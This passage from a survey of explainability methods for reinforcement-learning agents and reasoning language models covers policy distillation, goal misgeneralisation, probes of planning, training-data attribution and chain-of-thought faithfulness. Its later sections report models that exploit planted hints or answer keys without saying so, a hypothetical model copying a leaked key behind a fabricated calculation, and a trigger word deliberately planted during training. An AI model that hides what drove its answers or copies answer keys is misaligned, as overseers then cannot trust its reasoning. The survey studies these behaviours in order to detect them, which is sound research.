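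*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses arithmetic in a simpler way. It divides the states into regions, assigning each state to the region with the closest reference point, and fits one linear formula to the original agent's actions in each region. The algorithm starts with one region and adds more where the original agent's value estimates for the formulas' actions are lowest.

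One of their tests is MountainCar, in which a weak car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. In one run, three formulas were enough. Near the bottom of the valley, the force on the car was

−1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

where x is its position and v its velocity. A stationary car at x = −0.573 gets a force of −0.51, which pushes it left. If it is moving right at 0.02, the force is +0.29, which pushes it further right. The same formula therefore makes the car back up at first and speed up on the way down. Further up the right-hand slope, the force is always 1.

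The table compares these copies with VIPER's trees. The results for the formulas are averages over 20 runs.

| Method | Task | Size of copy | Original's return | Copy's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Cart-pole | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| VIPER | Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| VIPER | HalfCheetah | 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 |
| Deproost and colleagues | MountainCar | 5.8 formulas | 93.7 | 90.8 |
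| Deproost and colleagues | LunarLander | 55.9 formulas | 161.8 | 154.8 |
| Deproost and colleagues | BipedalWalker | 116.7 formulas | 313.0 | 226.0 |

The formulas lost 28 per cent of the return on BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot with 24 features. Deproost and colleagues also doubt that people can understand the boundaries between regions, which depend on the distances to all the neighbouring reference points.

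*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) translates policies into logical rules. A person first defines the terms, such as "carrying a shelf" or "goal to the east". Inductive logic programming then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the recorded states and actions. In a simulated warehouse, one learned rule was that a robot carrying a shelf for delivery turns right if there is a goal to the east.

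The rules sounded sensible but missed most of what the warehouse robots did. Veronese and colleagues measure fidelity by the activation rate, how often the rules give the action that the agent took. It rose from about 8 per cent at the start of training to almost 30 per cent at the end. Even this figure overstates fidelity, because the measure doesn't penalise rules for giving other actions as well, so a set of rules that recommended every action in every state would score 100 per cent.

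### Are large trees readable?

Bastani and colleagues describe trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes as relatively small, but they wanted trees that software could check rather than trees that people could read. Small size helps with checking. For each of five states in Pong, they calculated how far the state could change before the tree's action might change, which took less than 3 seconds per state. The same check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

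A tree as large as the Pong tree, which has 385 end points, may explain a single action well enough to a human reader, but it describes the whole policy poorly. To find out why the tree moved the paddle up, a reader follows one path, which would take about nine questions if the tree were evenly balanced, but understanding the whole policy means taking in all 385 end points.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) agree that one tree can become too large to explain anything. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they use a hierarchy of small trees to explain shields, which are programs that block an agent's riskier actions. The top tree classifies the current state as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe, and a second tree shows which actions the shield allows there. In their example, an obstacle is 4 metres ahead. The top tree classifies the state as critical because the distance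 is between 3 and 10 metres, and the second shows that the shield allows only braking because the distance is under 5 metres. If the user asks why the shield blocked another action, the software shows what could have followed. These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield itself. But they explain only what the agent may not do, so if the shield allows several actions, they don't show why the agent chose one of them.

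### Does a surrogate explain the original?

A manager who only wants to predict the robot may be satisfied with any copy that behaves the same way, but such a copy can still give the wrong reason for the robot's behaviour. If the lobby is busy only in the mornings, a tree that uses the time of day copies the robot as well as one that uses the crowd. VIPER's corrections would not help, because the lobby would never be empty in the morning while the tree was in control.

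A copy can also have faults that the original lacks. For a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. They then used verification software, which found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it, a fault the original network did not have. The researchers added one question to the tree and proved that the repaired version would never lose.

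The proof applies only to the tree, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree in place of the network. This also removes the doubt about whether the tree is faithful to the network, because the tree then makes the decisions. In Atari Pong, the replacement would lose no points, but replacing the BipedalWalker network with formulas would reduce the return by more than a quarter.

### Teaching a policy by example

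A developer can also choose examples that let people infer the reward function, which they can then use to predict what the robot will do in new situations. Researchers call this reasoning from actions to rewards inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the manager knows everything about the robot except the collision penalty, P. When she sees it avoid a busy lobby, she can infer that 8 − 0.2P is less than 5, so P is more than 15. If it then crosses a quieter lobby, where the chance of a collision is 0.1, then 8 − 0.1P must be more than 5, so P is less than 30.

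She would learn much less from the near-collision that HIGHLIGHTS ranks first. The robot waits for the person if 7 is more than 8 − P, so she could infer only that the penalty is above 1. Close choices reveal more about how an agent weighs its rewards than obvious ones do. All these inferences assume that the robot is responding to the crowd, so they would mislead her about the robot that avoids the lobby every morning. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cites earlier research in which people learned to anticipate an agent after enough examples, although some behaviour remained partly unpredictable.

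Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested whether it helps to show people mistakes as well as correct demonstrations, as some mathematics teachers do. The 39 participants learned how two robots moved around small grids. One was a taxi that delivered packages and avoided mud, which Narayan disguised as coloured squares so that people could not rely on what they already knew. Everyone saw the same demonstrations and then answered test questions about new grids, with feedback. One group only predicted the robot's route. Another also explained each prediction in writing. The third saw a wrong route, based on common mistakes in an earlier study, and had to explain and correct the error. Thirty participants returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later.

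The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how many routes they got right, how serious their errors were, or how demanding they found the task. Both groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the two tests, while the group that only made predictions got slightly worse. Narayan presents this in the abstract as a sign of better retention, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for the seriousness of errors), and only 8 to 12 people in each group returned.

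Most participants who wrote explanations referred mainly to rewards and costs, and those who did predicted the robots' behavior better than most of the others. This fits the assumption that people infer rewards from actions, but people who are good at such puzzles may simply be more likely to explain them in terms of rewards and costs.

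## Finding an agent's goals and plans, and the experience behind them

Narayan's participants inferred a robot's goal by watching where it went. This can fail even when the observer reasons well, because two agents with different goals may act identically in every situation observed so far. Watching an agent also doesn't show whether it plans its moves in advance, or which past experiences it learned them from. To find out, researchers have changed agents' surroundings, altered the activity inside their networks and traced behaviour back to training data.

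### Right reward, wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin without hitting enemies or obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents to play it with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The software generated many different levels, so an agent couldn't memorise a route, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When tested in levels with the coin somewhere else, the agents still dodged the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

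Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in a new environment keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue something other than the intended reward. The reward function was correct, but during training, going right and getting the coin always earned the same reward, so the rewards did not favour learning one over the other. The researchers think going right was probably easier to learn.

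"Going right" was a guess at the agents' goal, since they might have been heading for the wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, the agent went straight through and kept going right.

The same test showed that an agent's value estimates can be a misleading guide to its goal. Each agent had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the expected return from each state and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no clear difference to its estimates. Someone who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but the actor ran past it.

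Agents learned different wrong goals in other games. In one maze, they learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered them a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape. In another game, agents trained in mazes where keys were scarce and earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In mazes with plenty of keys, they went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

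More varied training helps, but it is hard to predict how much variety is enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere. But in a maze where the reward was always near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to make that area quite large before agents stopped relying on the location. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another approach, in which an agent kept learning in the test levels without any information about rewards there and came to pursue the coin.

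An agent that fails in a new environment may have no goal at all. To test this, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's route would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that went to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation needs a list of every possible goal, which is easy to write for the squares of a grid but not for most real tasks.

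### Why behaviour fits many reward functions

The delivery robot shows how large the ambiguity can be. Suppose the lobby is busy every morning and empty every evening. The managers' reward function includes a collision penalty of 20. An alternative has no penalty for collisions but takes away 4 points whenever the robot enters the lobby in the morning. These are the returns for the lobby and the corridor under each:

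| Situation | Managers' rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Busy morning | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 |
| Empty evening | 8 and 5 | 8 and 5 |
| Empty morning | 8 and 5 | 4 and 5 |
| Busy evening | 4 and 5 | 8 and 5 |

Only the first two situations ever occur in this building, and in both, the two functions produce the same choices and even the same Q-values. But on a busy evening, a robot with the alternative goal would drive into the crowd. A single test on an unusual day would reveal this difference, which can't be seen in any number of ordinary runs.

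Some ambiguity about the reward function is harmless. If the managers doubled every reward, to +20, −2 and −40, the busy lobby would return 8 and the corridor 10. The robot would make the same choices in any building, so no experiment on its behaviour could detect the change. Some reward functions always lead to the same behaviour like this, while others only appear equivalent because the agent has not yet faced a situation where they would lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues take this distinction from Amin and Singh's work on inverse reinforcement learning.

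Even a well-tested goal only summarises behaviour. "It goes right" predicts what the CoinRun agent will do, but the agent's network may contain nothing that represents the end of the level. The agent might press the same button in response to each image unless something is in the way.

### Does the agent plan?

Like other agents that use Q-learning, the delivery robot is model-free, meaning that it has no separate model for predicting what its actions will do. It picks the larger number in its table of Q-values, and the 4 for the busy lobby is an average from past runs. Nothing in the table predicts a collision, so "It foresaw a collision" would be a false explanation of the robot's turn.

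A neural network trained in a model-free way might still learn to make such predictions internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was a DRC, a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. These agents solve more puzzles if researchers make them wait a few steps before they start, which looks like planning but could have other causes.

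Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They first looked for two pieces of information about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

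They searched for this information with probes. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to read something from a network's internal activity. In each layer, this network has 32 numbers for every square, g. The probe gives each possible answer k a score

lₖ = wₖ · g

by multiplying the 32 numbers by 32 weights and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score is its prediction. With five answers, a probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. As a check, they trained similar probes on the board instead of the network's activity, and these did far worse. The network therefore contained information about the agent's future moves that a simple probe could not get from the board.

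When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive passes through the network, several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the agent began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, its predicted moves became more accurate with each pass, as expected if it was using the time to improve a plan.

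### Why a successful probe proves little

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use what the probe finds. It can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with its target. Suppose a developer takes the robot that avoids the lobby every morning and trains a probe on its network to detect whether the lobby is busy. If the lobby is busy every morning and at no other time, the probe could always be right even though the network encodes only the hour.

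An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the internal activity and watches whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues did this by adding a probe's weights for one answer to the network's numbers for a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

They designed puzzles with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. To divert it, they added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They tested this on 200 puzzles with routes the agent walks and 200 with routes along which it pushes a box. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also added random weights of similar size.

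| Route changed | Layer | Success with probe's weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set to the next. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. The comparison with random weights is therefore essential, because a 56 per cent success rate would look more impressive without it. The result for boxes in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random weights hardly ever produced that change.

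Interventions don't prove that a researcher has labelled the information correctly. If the developer strengthened the signal the probe detects as "busy" in the robot that registers only the hour, the robot would take the corridor, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it responds to crowds. This mistake is less likely in Bush and colleagues' study because their agent played thousands of different puzzles, and few accidental patterns would hold across all of them.

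Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Versions whose future moves the probes could predict more accurately also gained more from extra computing time. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* plans is weaker, because it rests largely on examples of the agent abandoning bad routes. They also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

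### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out part of the planning procedure. They studied another DRC agent and found that they could read its plans without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. In many of them, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction, or step that way itself. They inspected every channel by hand and classified 59 as path channels.

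To test this classification, they erased what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because there were more path channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of them, and the drop was still 41.3 per cent. They could also change the agent's next action by altering these channels. This worked 86 per cent of the time with channels for box movements, compared with 83 per cent for probes. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53 and 21 per cent respectively.

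The plan starts as short segments next to the boxes and targets. Small blocks of weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, then lengthen each segment one square at a time. For example, if "push right" is active on one square, a kernel activates it on the next square to the right. Other kernels extend segments backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. At an obstacle, the channel gets a negative number, which the same kernels pass back along the route. This removes the route's last few steps, so another route can replace it. When routes conflict, the one with the strongest activity suppresses the rest.

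This account led to a successful prediction. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and longer routes tended to fade before they were complete. The researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 board by multiplying the kernels' weights by 1.4. They also found similar channels and kernels in four other agents, trained separately.

They describe the work as partial, and could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Sokoban also suits this kind of analysis unusually well, because the network has a set of numbers for every square and can represent its plan square by square. A robot that steers by camera images may not represent its plans this way.

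### Chess ideas that had no name

Bush and colleagues decided in advance what to look for. This wouldn't work for ideas that people don't have yet. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for such ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with those it rejected, and looked for a set of weights v that satisfied

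v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every move t. Here z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen continuation and z⁻ its activity along a rejected one. Among the solutions, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave most weights at zero. For ideas that involve preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

Many of the ideas applied to only one position or repeated what players already knew. To remove the first group, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each idea. This version had chosen the same moves as the final version less than 20 per cent of the time. They kept an idea only if the training helped the earlier version with positions it had not seen, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the ideas. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining ideas because patterns from human games could account for them about as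 well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters, all among the world's best players, took part in the final test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these scores:

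| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop solely to provoke a pawn move, then retreated. The pawn move weakened the black king's position enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to its final square, and called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the solution. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that idea at first, and two of four new ones afterwards.

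All four grandmasters improved, but by only one to five puzzles each, and the second set may have been easier. The researchers didn't test how the grandmasters do after studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. They did make that comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from related positions.

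The study is also better evidence that people can learn from these ideas than that AlphaZero uses them. Schut and colleagues strengthened an idea in the network and found that AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, but they did this only for themes that chess players had already labelled, not for the new ideas.

### Which experience taught it that?

Training-data attribution means trying to identify the examples that gave a model a particular behaviour. The most direct way is to remove some examples, retrain the model and see what changes.

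Suppose the delivery robot learned from a fixed set of recordings that includes 100 crossings of a busy lobby, 20 of them with a collision. The average return is 4, so the robot takes the corridor. Removing one collision raises the average to about 4.2, and the robot still takes the corridor, so by this test no single collision made a difference. Removing six raises the average to just over 5, and the robot takes the lobby. The explanation therefore has to refer to a group of runs, and any six collisions would do equally well.

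*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recordings. There are far too many possible groups of trajectories to test them all, so the method clusters similar trajectories and, for each cluster, trains a new agent with that cluster left out, as Rajapakse and colleagues later did in TREX. It then finds the new agent whose action differs most from the original agent's in the situation to be explained. If several tie, it chooses the one whose training data changed least. It attributes the original agent's action to the cluster left out of the chosen agent's training data.

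In a small grid with lava, 60 trajectories formed ten clusters, and all the attributed actions were attributed to just three of those clusters. Some actions were attributed to trajectories that never passed through the square where the agent acted. This is plausible, because an agent learns the value of a turn from what comes later on the route.

The results for Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, are harder to interpret. Whichever cluster was removed, the retrained agent disagreed with the original in 90 to 94 per cent of situations. If removing any cluster changes nearly every action, those changes are weak evidence of a particular cluster's influence. Retraining without random groups of the same size would show how much of the disagreement came from retraining alone. Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original agent's estimated return matched or exceeded those of all the retrained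 agents, but in their figures two of the eight Seaquest agents had higher estimates.

In a human study, ten people chose the trajectory they thought best explained an action in the grid, and 70 per cent of the choices matched the method's. This shows that the explanations often seem sensible, not that they are correct. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the work. They found partial support for three of its main claims, but could not support the one based on the human study.

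A long trajectory may also contain several unrelated behaviours. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides trajectories into shorter segments and attributes actions to those.

### When the agent produces its own data

When an agent learns by acting, its policy determines what data it collects, so removing one early experience can change the data it collects later. By contrast, removing one scan from a tumour classifier's training data leaves all the other scans the same.

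The robot in the earlier example was still learning and had just come to prefer the lobby, with estimates of about 5.25 for the lobby and 5 for the corridor. If it hits someone on its next crossing, the estimate for the lobby falls to 5.25 + 0.1 × (−12 − 5.25), or about 3.5. From then on it takes the corridor except when it explores, so its log fills with corridor runs. Without the collision, it would have kept using the lobby and recorded more crossings there, possibly including other collisions. Deleting the collision from the log and retraining on the rest would not recreate that history, because most of the later runs happened only because of the collision.

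Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, get around this by explaining only one round of training at a time. They study PPO, a widely used algorithm that collects a batch of experience with the current policy, updates the policy on that batch, then discards the batch and collects another. Within a round, the data are fixed. The method gives each record zᵢ in the batch an influence score:

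Iᵢ = Σⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇L(θⱼ, zᵢ)

θ stands for the network's settings, and the sum covers the updates in the round that used the record. The function f measures what someone wants to explain, such as the logarithm of the probability of an action. Its gradient, ∇f, lists how fast f would change with each setting. L is the objective that training tries to increase, so ∇L shows how the record pushes those settings. The inner product multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. It is positive if the record pushed the network towards the behaviour and negative if it pushed the network away.

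We can calculate this by hand for a robot with only one setting, x, its preference for the corridor when the lobby is busy. At first x = 0 and it takes each route half the time, for an average return of 4.5. PPO uses the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. At the start of a round, L is the advantage multiplied by the logarithm of the probability of the action taken. If f is the logarithm of the probability of taking the corridor, its gradient at x = 0 is 0.5, and the scores are:

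| Record | Return | Advantage | Gradient of L | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| Lobby, no collision | 8 | +3.5 | −1.75 | −0.875 |
| Lobby, collision | −12 | −16.5 | +8.25 | +4.125 |

One collision outweighs four safe crossings, whose scores add up to −3.5. The robot learns to take the corridor mainly from the rare runs in which it did not take it.

Hu and colleagues also used the expected return as the target to find records that made learning worse. These typically had wrong advantage estimates. In one navigation task, the agent moved away from its goal, but the algorithm rated the action as better than expected. In a driving task, Hu and colleagues traced how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had turned out well or another action had turned out badly, regardless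 of the traffic. Later, they were those in which the agent was close behind another car. Near the end of training, the influence scores were mostly noise.

Removing harmful records before each update cut the training rounds needed to match normal training by 20 to 67 per cent, depending on the task. Removing records at random made training worse, so the scores contained useful information. But they show only which way each record pushed the policy in that round, not what the agent would have become without it. If a collision sends the robot down the corridor for the next month, the collision's score leaves out the effect of the data the robot collects there. Rachum and colleagues also note this limit. They propose using a behaviour measure as f, so that the scores would apply to a recurring behaviour instead of one action, but have not tested this.

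### Checking attribution against a known cause

In most of these experiments, nobody knows which records caused the behaviour. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, solved this by planting a behaviour in a small language model. After a short warm-up on ten examples, the model was trained by reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, some of its answers received a bonus if they contained the nonsense word "QZXBT", and the model learned to produce that word in response to prompts containing "frobnitz". After three separate training runs with the same settings, the word appeared in answers to 100, 40 and 70 per cent of the test prompts. A good attribution method should identify the answers that received the bonus.

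Several gradient methods appeared to do this, with results over four times better than chance. But Nautiyal also ranked training steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about the behaviour, and this matched or beat the best method in two of the three training runs. The algorithm learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. The bonus created such differences, so steps with a bonus tended to have large gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning a lot, rather than the answers that taught it the word. A version of Hu and colleagues' approach that used only recent training scored zero, since the bonus had ended long before.

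Results for individual answers were unstable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, one method scored 0.624 for one of the trained models, but only 0.526 when Nautiyal had the same model generate a new set of answers. Looking only at the nonsense word instead of the whole answer was more promising. The word's gradients pointed in a consistent direction in all three runs, provided the target came from real answers containing the word.

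Retraining gave much clearer results. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without the answers that had received the bonus. The share of test prompts that produced the word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in the three runs. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect. The model also generates new data during retraining, so this method can capture later effects that scores for a single round miss. But Nautiyal already knew which answers to remove. For a behaviour that nobody planted, an investigator would first have to find candidate answers, probably with a gradient method.

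## Explaining language models trained by reinforcement learning

Nautiyal could check the attribution methods because the bonus for the nonsense word was a known cause. Chatbot developers can't check them this way, because their models learn from many thousands of rewards. But unlike the delivery robot, many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in words anyone can read.

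A language model fits the formal description of an agent. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The policy is the network's set of probabilities for the next token, and a finished answer is one trajectory.

### Where the rewards come from

Rewards reach language models by two main routes. The older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers first train a model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on people's choices between answers and use its scores as the reward. Reward models typically treat the difference between two scores as a prediction of what people will choose:

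P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time.

The newer method uses software instead of human raters to check answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, in this way. DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and text that followed a set format, without constraining the reasoning itself. During training, the model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added example conversations and a reward for keeping to one language. These changes made the reasoning easier to read but did not guarantee that it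 was accurate.

### One update by hand

R1's training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to one prompt and compares them with each other. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose the prompt describes the delivery robot's rewards and asks for its average return on a two-step route with a 0.2 chance of one collision. The correct answer is 4. The model produces four answers, with a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5:

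| Answer | Written reasoning | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−12) | 4 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | The same formula, then a slip in the subtraction | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 10 − 2, with collisions left out | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 10 − 2 = 8, halved "because the route is risky" | 4 | 1 | +1 |

To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each answer as one action and assume that the model picks each of the four with a probability of 0.25. With a step size of 1, the update adds a quarter of the advantage to each answer's score, which was 0. Answers 1 and 4 now have a probability of

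e^0.25 / (2e^0.25 + 2e^−0.25) = 0.31

and answers 2 and 3 fall to 0.19. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing.

The algorithm applies the same advantage to every token in an answer. It gives the false rule in answer 4 as much credit as the valid calculation in answer 1, and it penalizes the correct formula in answer 2 for a later mistake. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that nearly all current methods of this kind still use one advantage for the whole answer. The effect still varies between tokens, and *Not only where, But when* (2026) reports that a small fraction of them dominates the updates.

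More questions would expose the false rule. With a collision penalty of 10, for example, the correct answer is 6, but halving still gives 4. Varied questions therefore push a model towards reasoning that works.

They do not push it towards faithful reasoning. Suppose the answer key has leaked into every prompt. The model could copy the 4 from the key and then write out the calculation from answer 1. Each line would be correct and the reward would be 1, on this question and all later ones, but the calculation would not be the reason it answered 4. Some developers use a second reward model to score each step of the reasoning. That would catch the false rule, but it might not catch the copying, because every step is valid.

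### Do models mention what influenced them?

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested for this kind of copying by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where the hint had influenced the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

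Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six kinds of hint. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. In 69.7 per cent of these cases overall, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference.

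Young used a second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. The two methods gave very different results for some hints. The table leaves out the sixth kind of hint, which only reordered the options.

| Hint | Claude's judgement | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
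| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion ranks second from bottom by one method and first by the other, probably because reasoning can mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A reader who wants to know why the model chose that answer needs the stricter standard.

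The figures also depend on the wording of the hints. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found, and Young attributes this partly to more explicit hints. In addition, each model answered each question only once without a hint. A model whose answers varied between runs might have switched to the suggested answer by chance, and the study would have counted its response as unfaithful if it didn't mention the hint.

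Young found a larger gap between the reasoning and the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody had asked the models to list what influenced them. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't find out about the hint.

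The problem also appears without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, then "yes" again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the model may have been inclined to answer "yes" before it produced either. Models trained to reason at length did better on these tests but were not entirely faithful.

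### When the reasoning is worth reading

The best argument for reading a language model's reasoning is that the model sometimes uses it to reach the answer. A model may need intermediate steps to solve a hard problem, just as most people need to write things down to multiply two four-digit numbers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. But it also cites evidence of a model that kept producing reasoning long after it had settled on its answer.

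A researcher can test which of these is happening by putting an error into the reasoning and letting the model continue. If someone changes "6.4 − 2.4 = 4" to "6.4 − 2.4 = 3" and the model then answers 3, the answer depended on that line. If it still answers 4, it either ignored the line or corrected the error without writing the correction down. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used such errors and found that the reasoning's influence depends on the task's difficulty.

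*Position* (2026) describes another test, which changes the facts the model gave as its reasons. Suppose a model recommends the corridor "because the lobby is busy". If it still recommends the corridor after someone changes the prompt to describe an empty lobby, the stated reason was false or at least incomplete.

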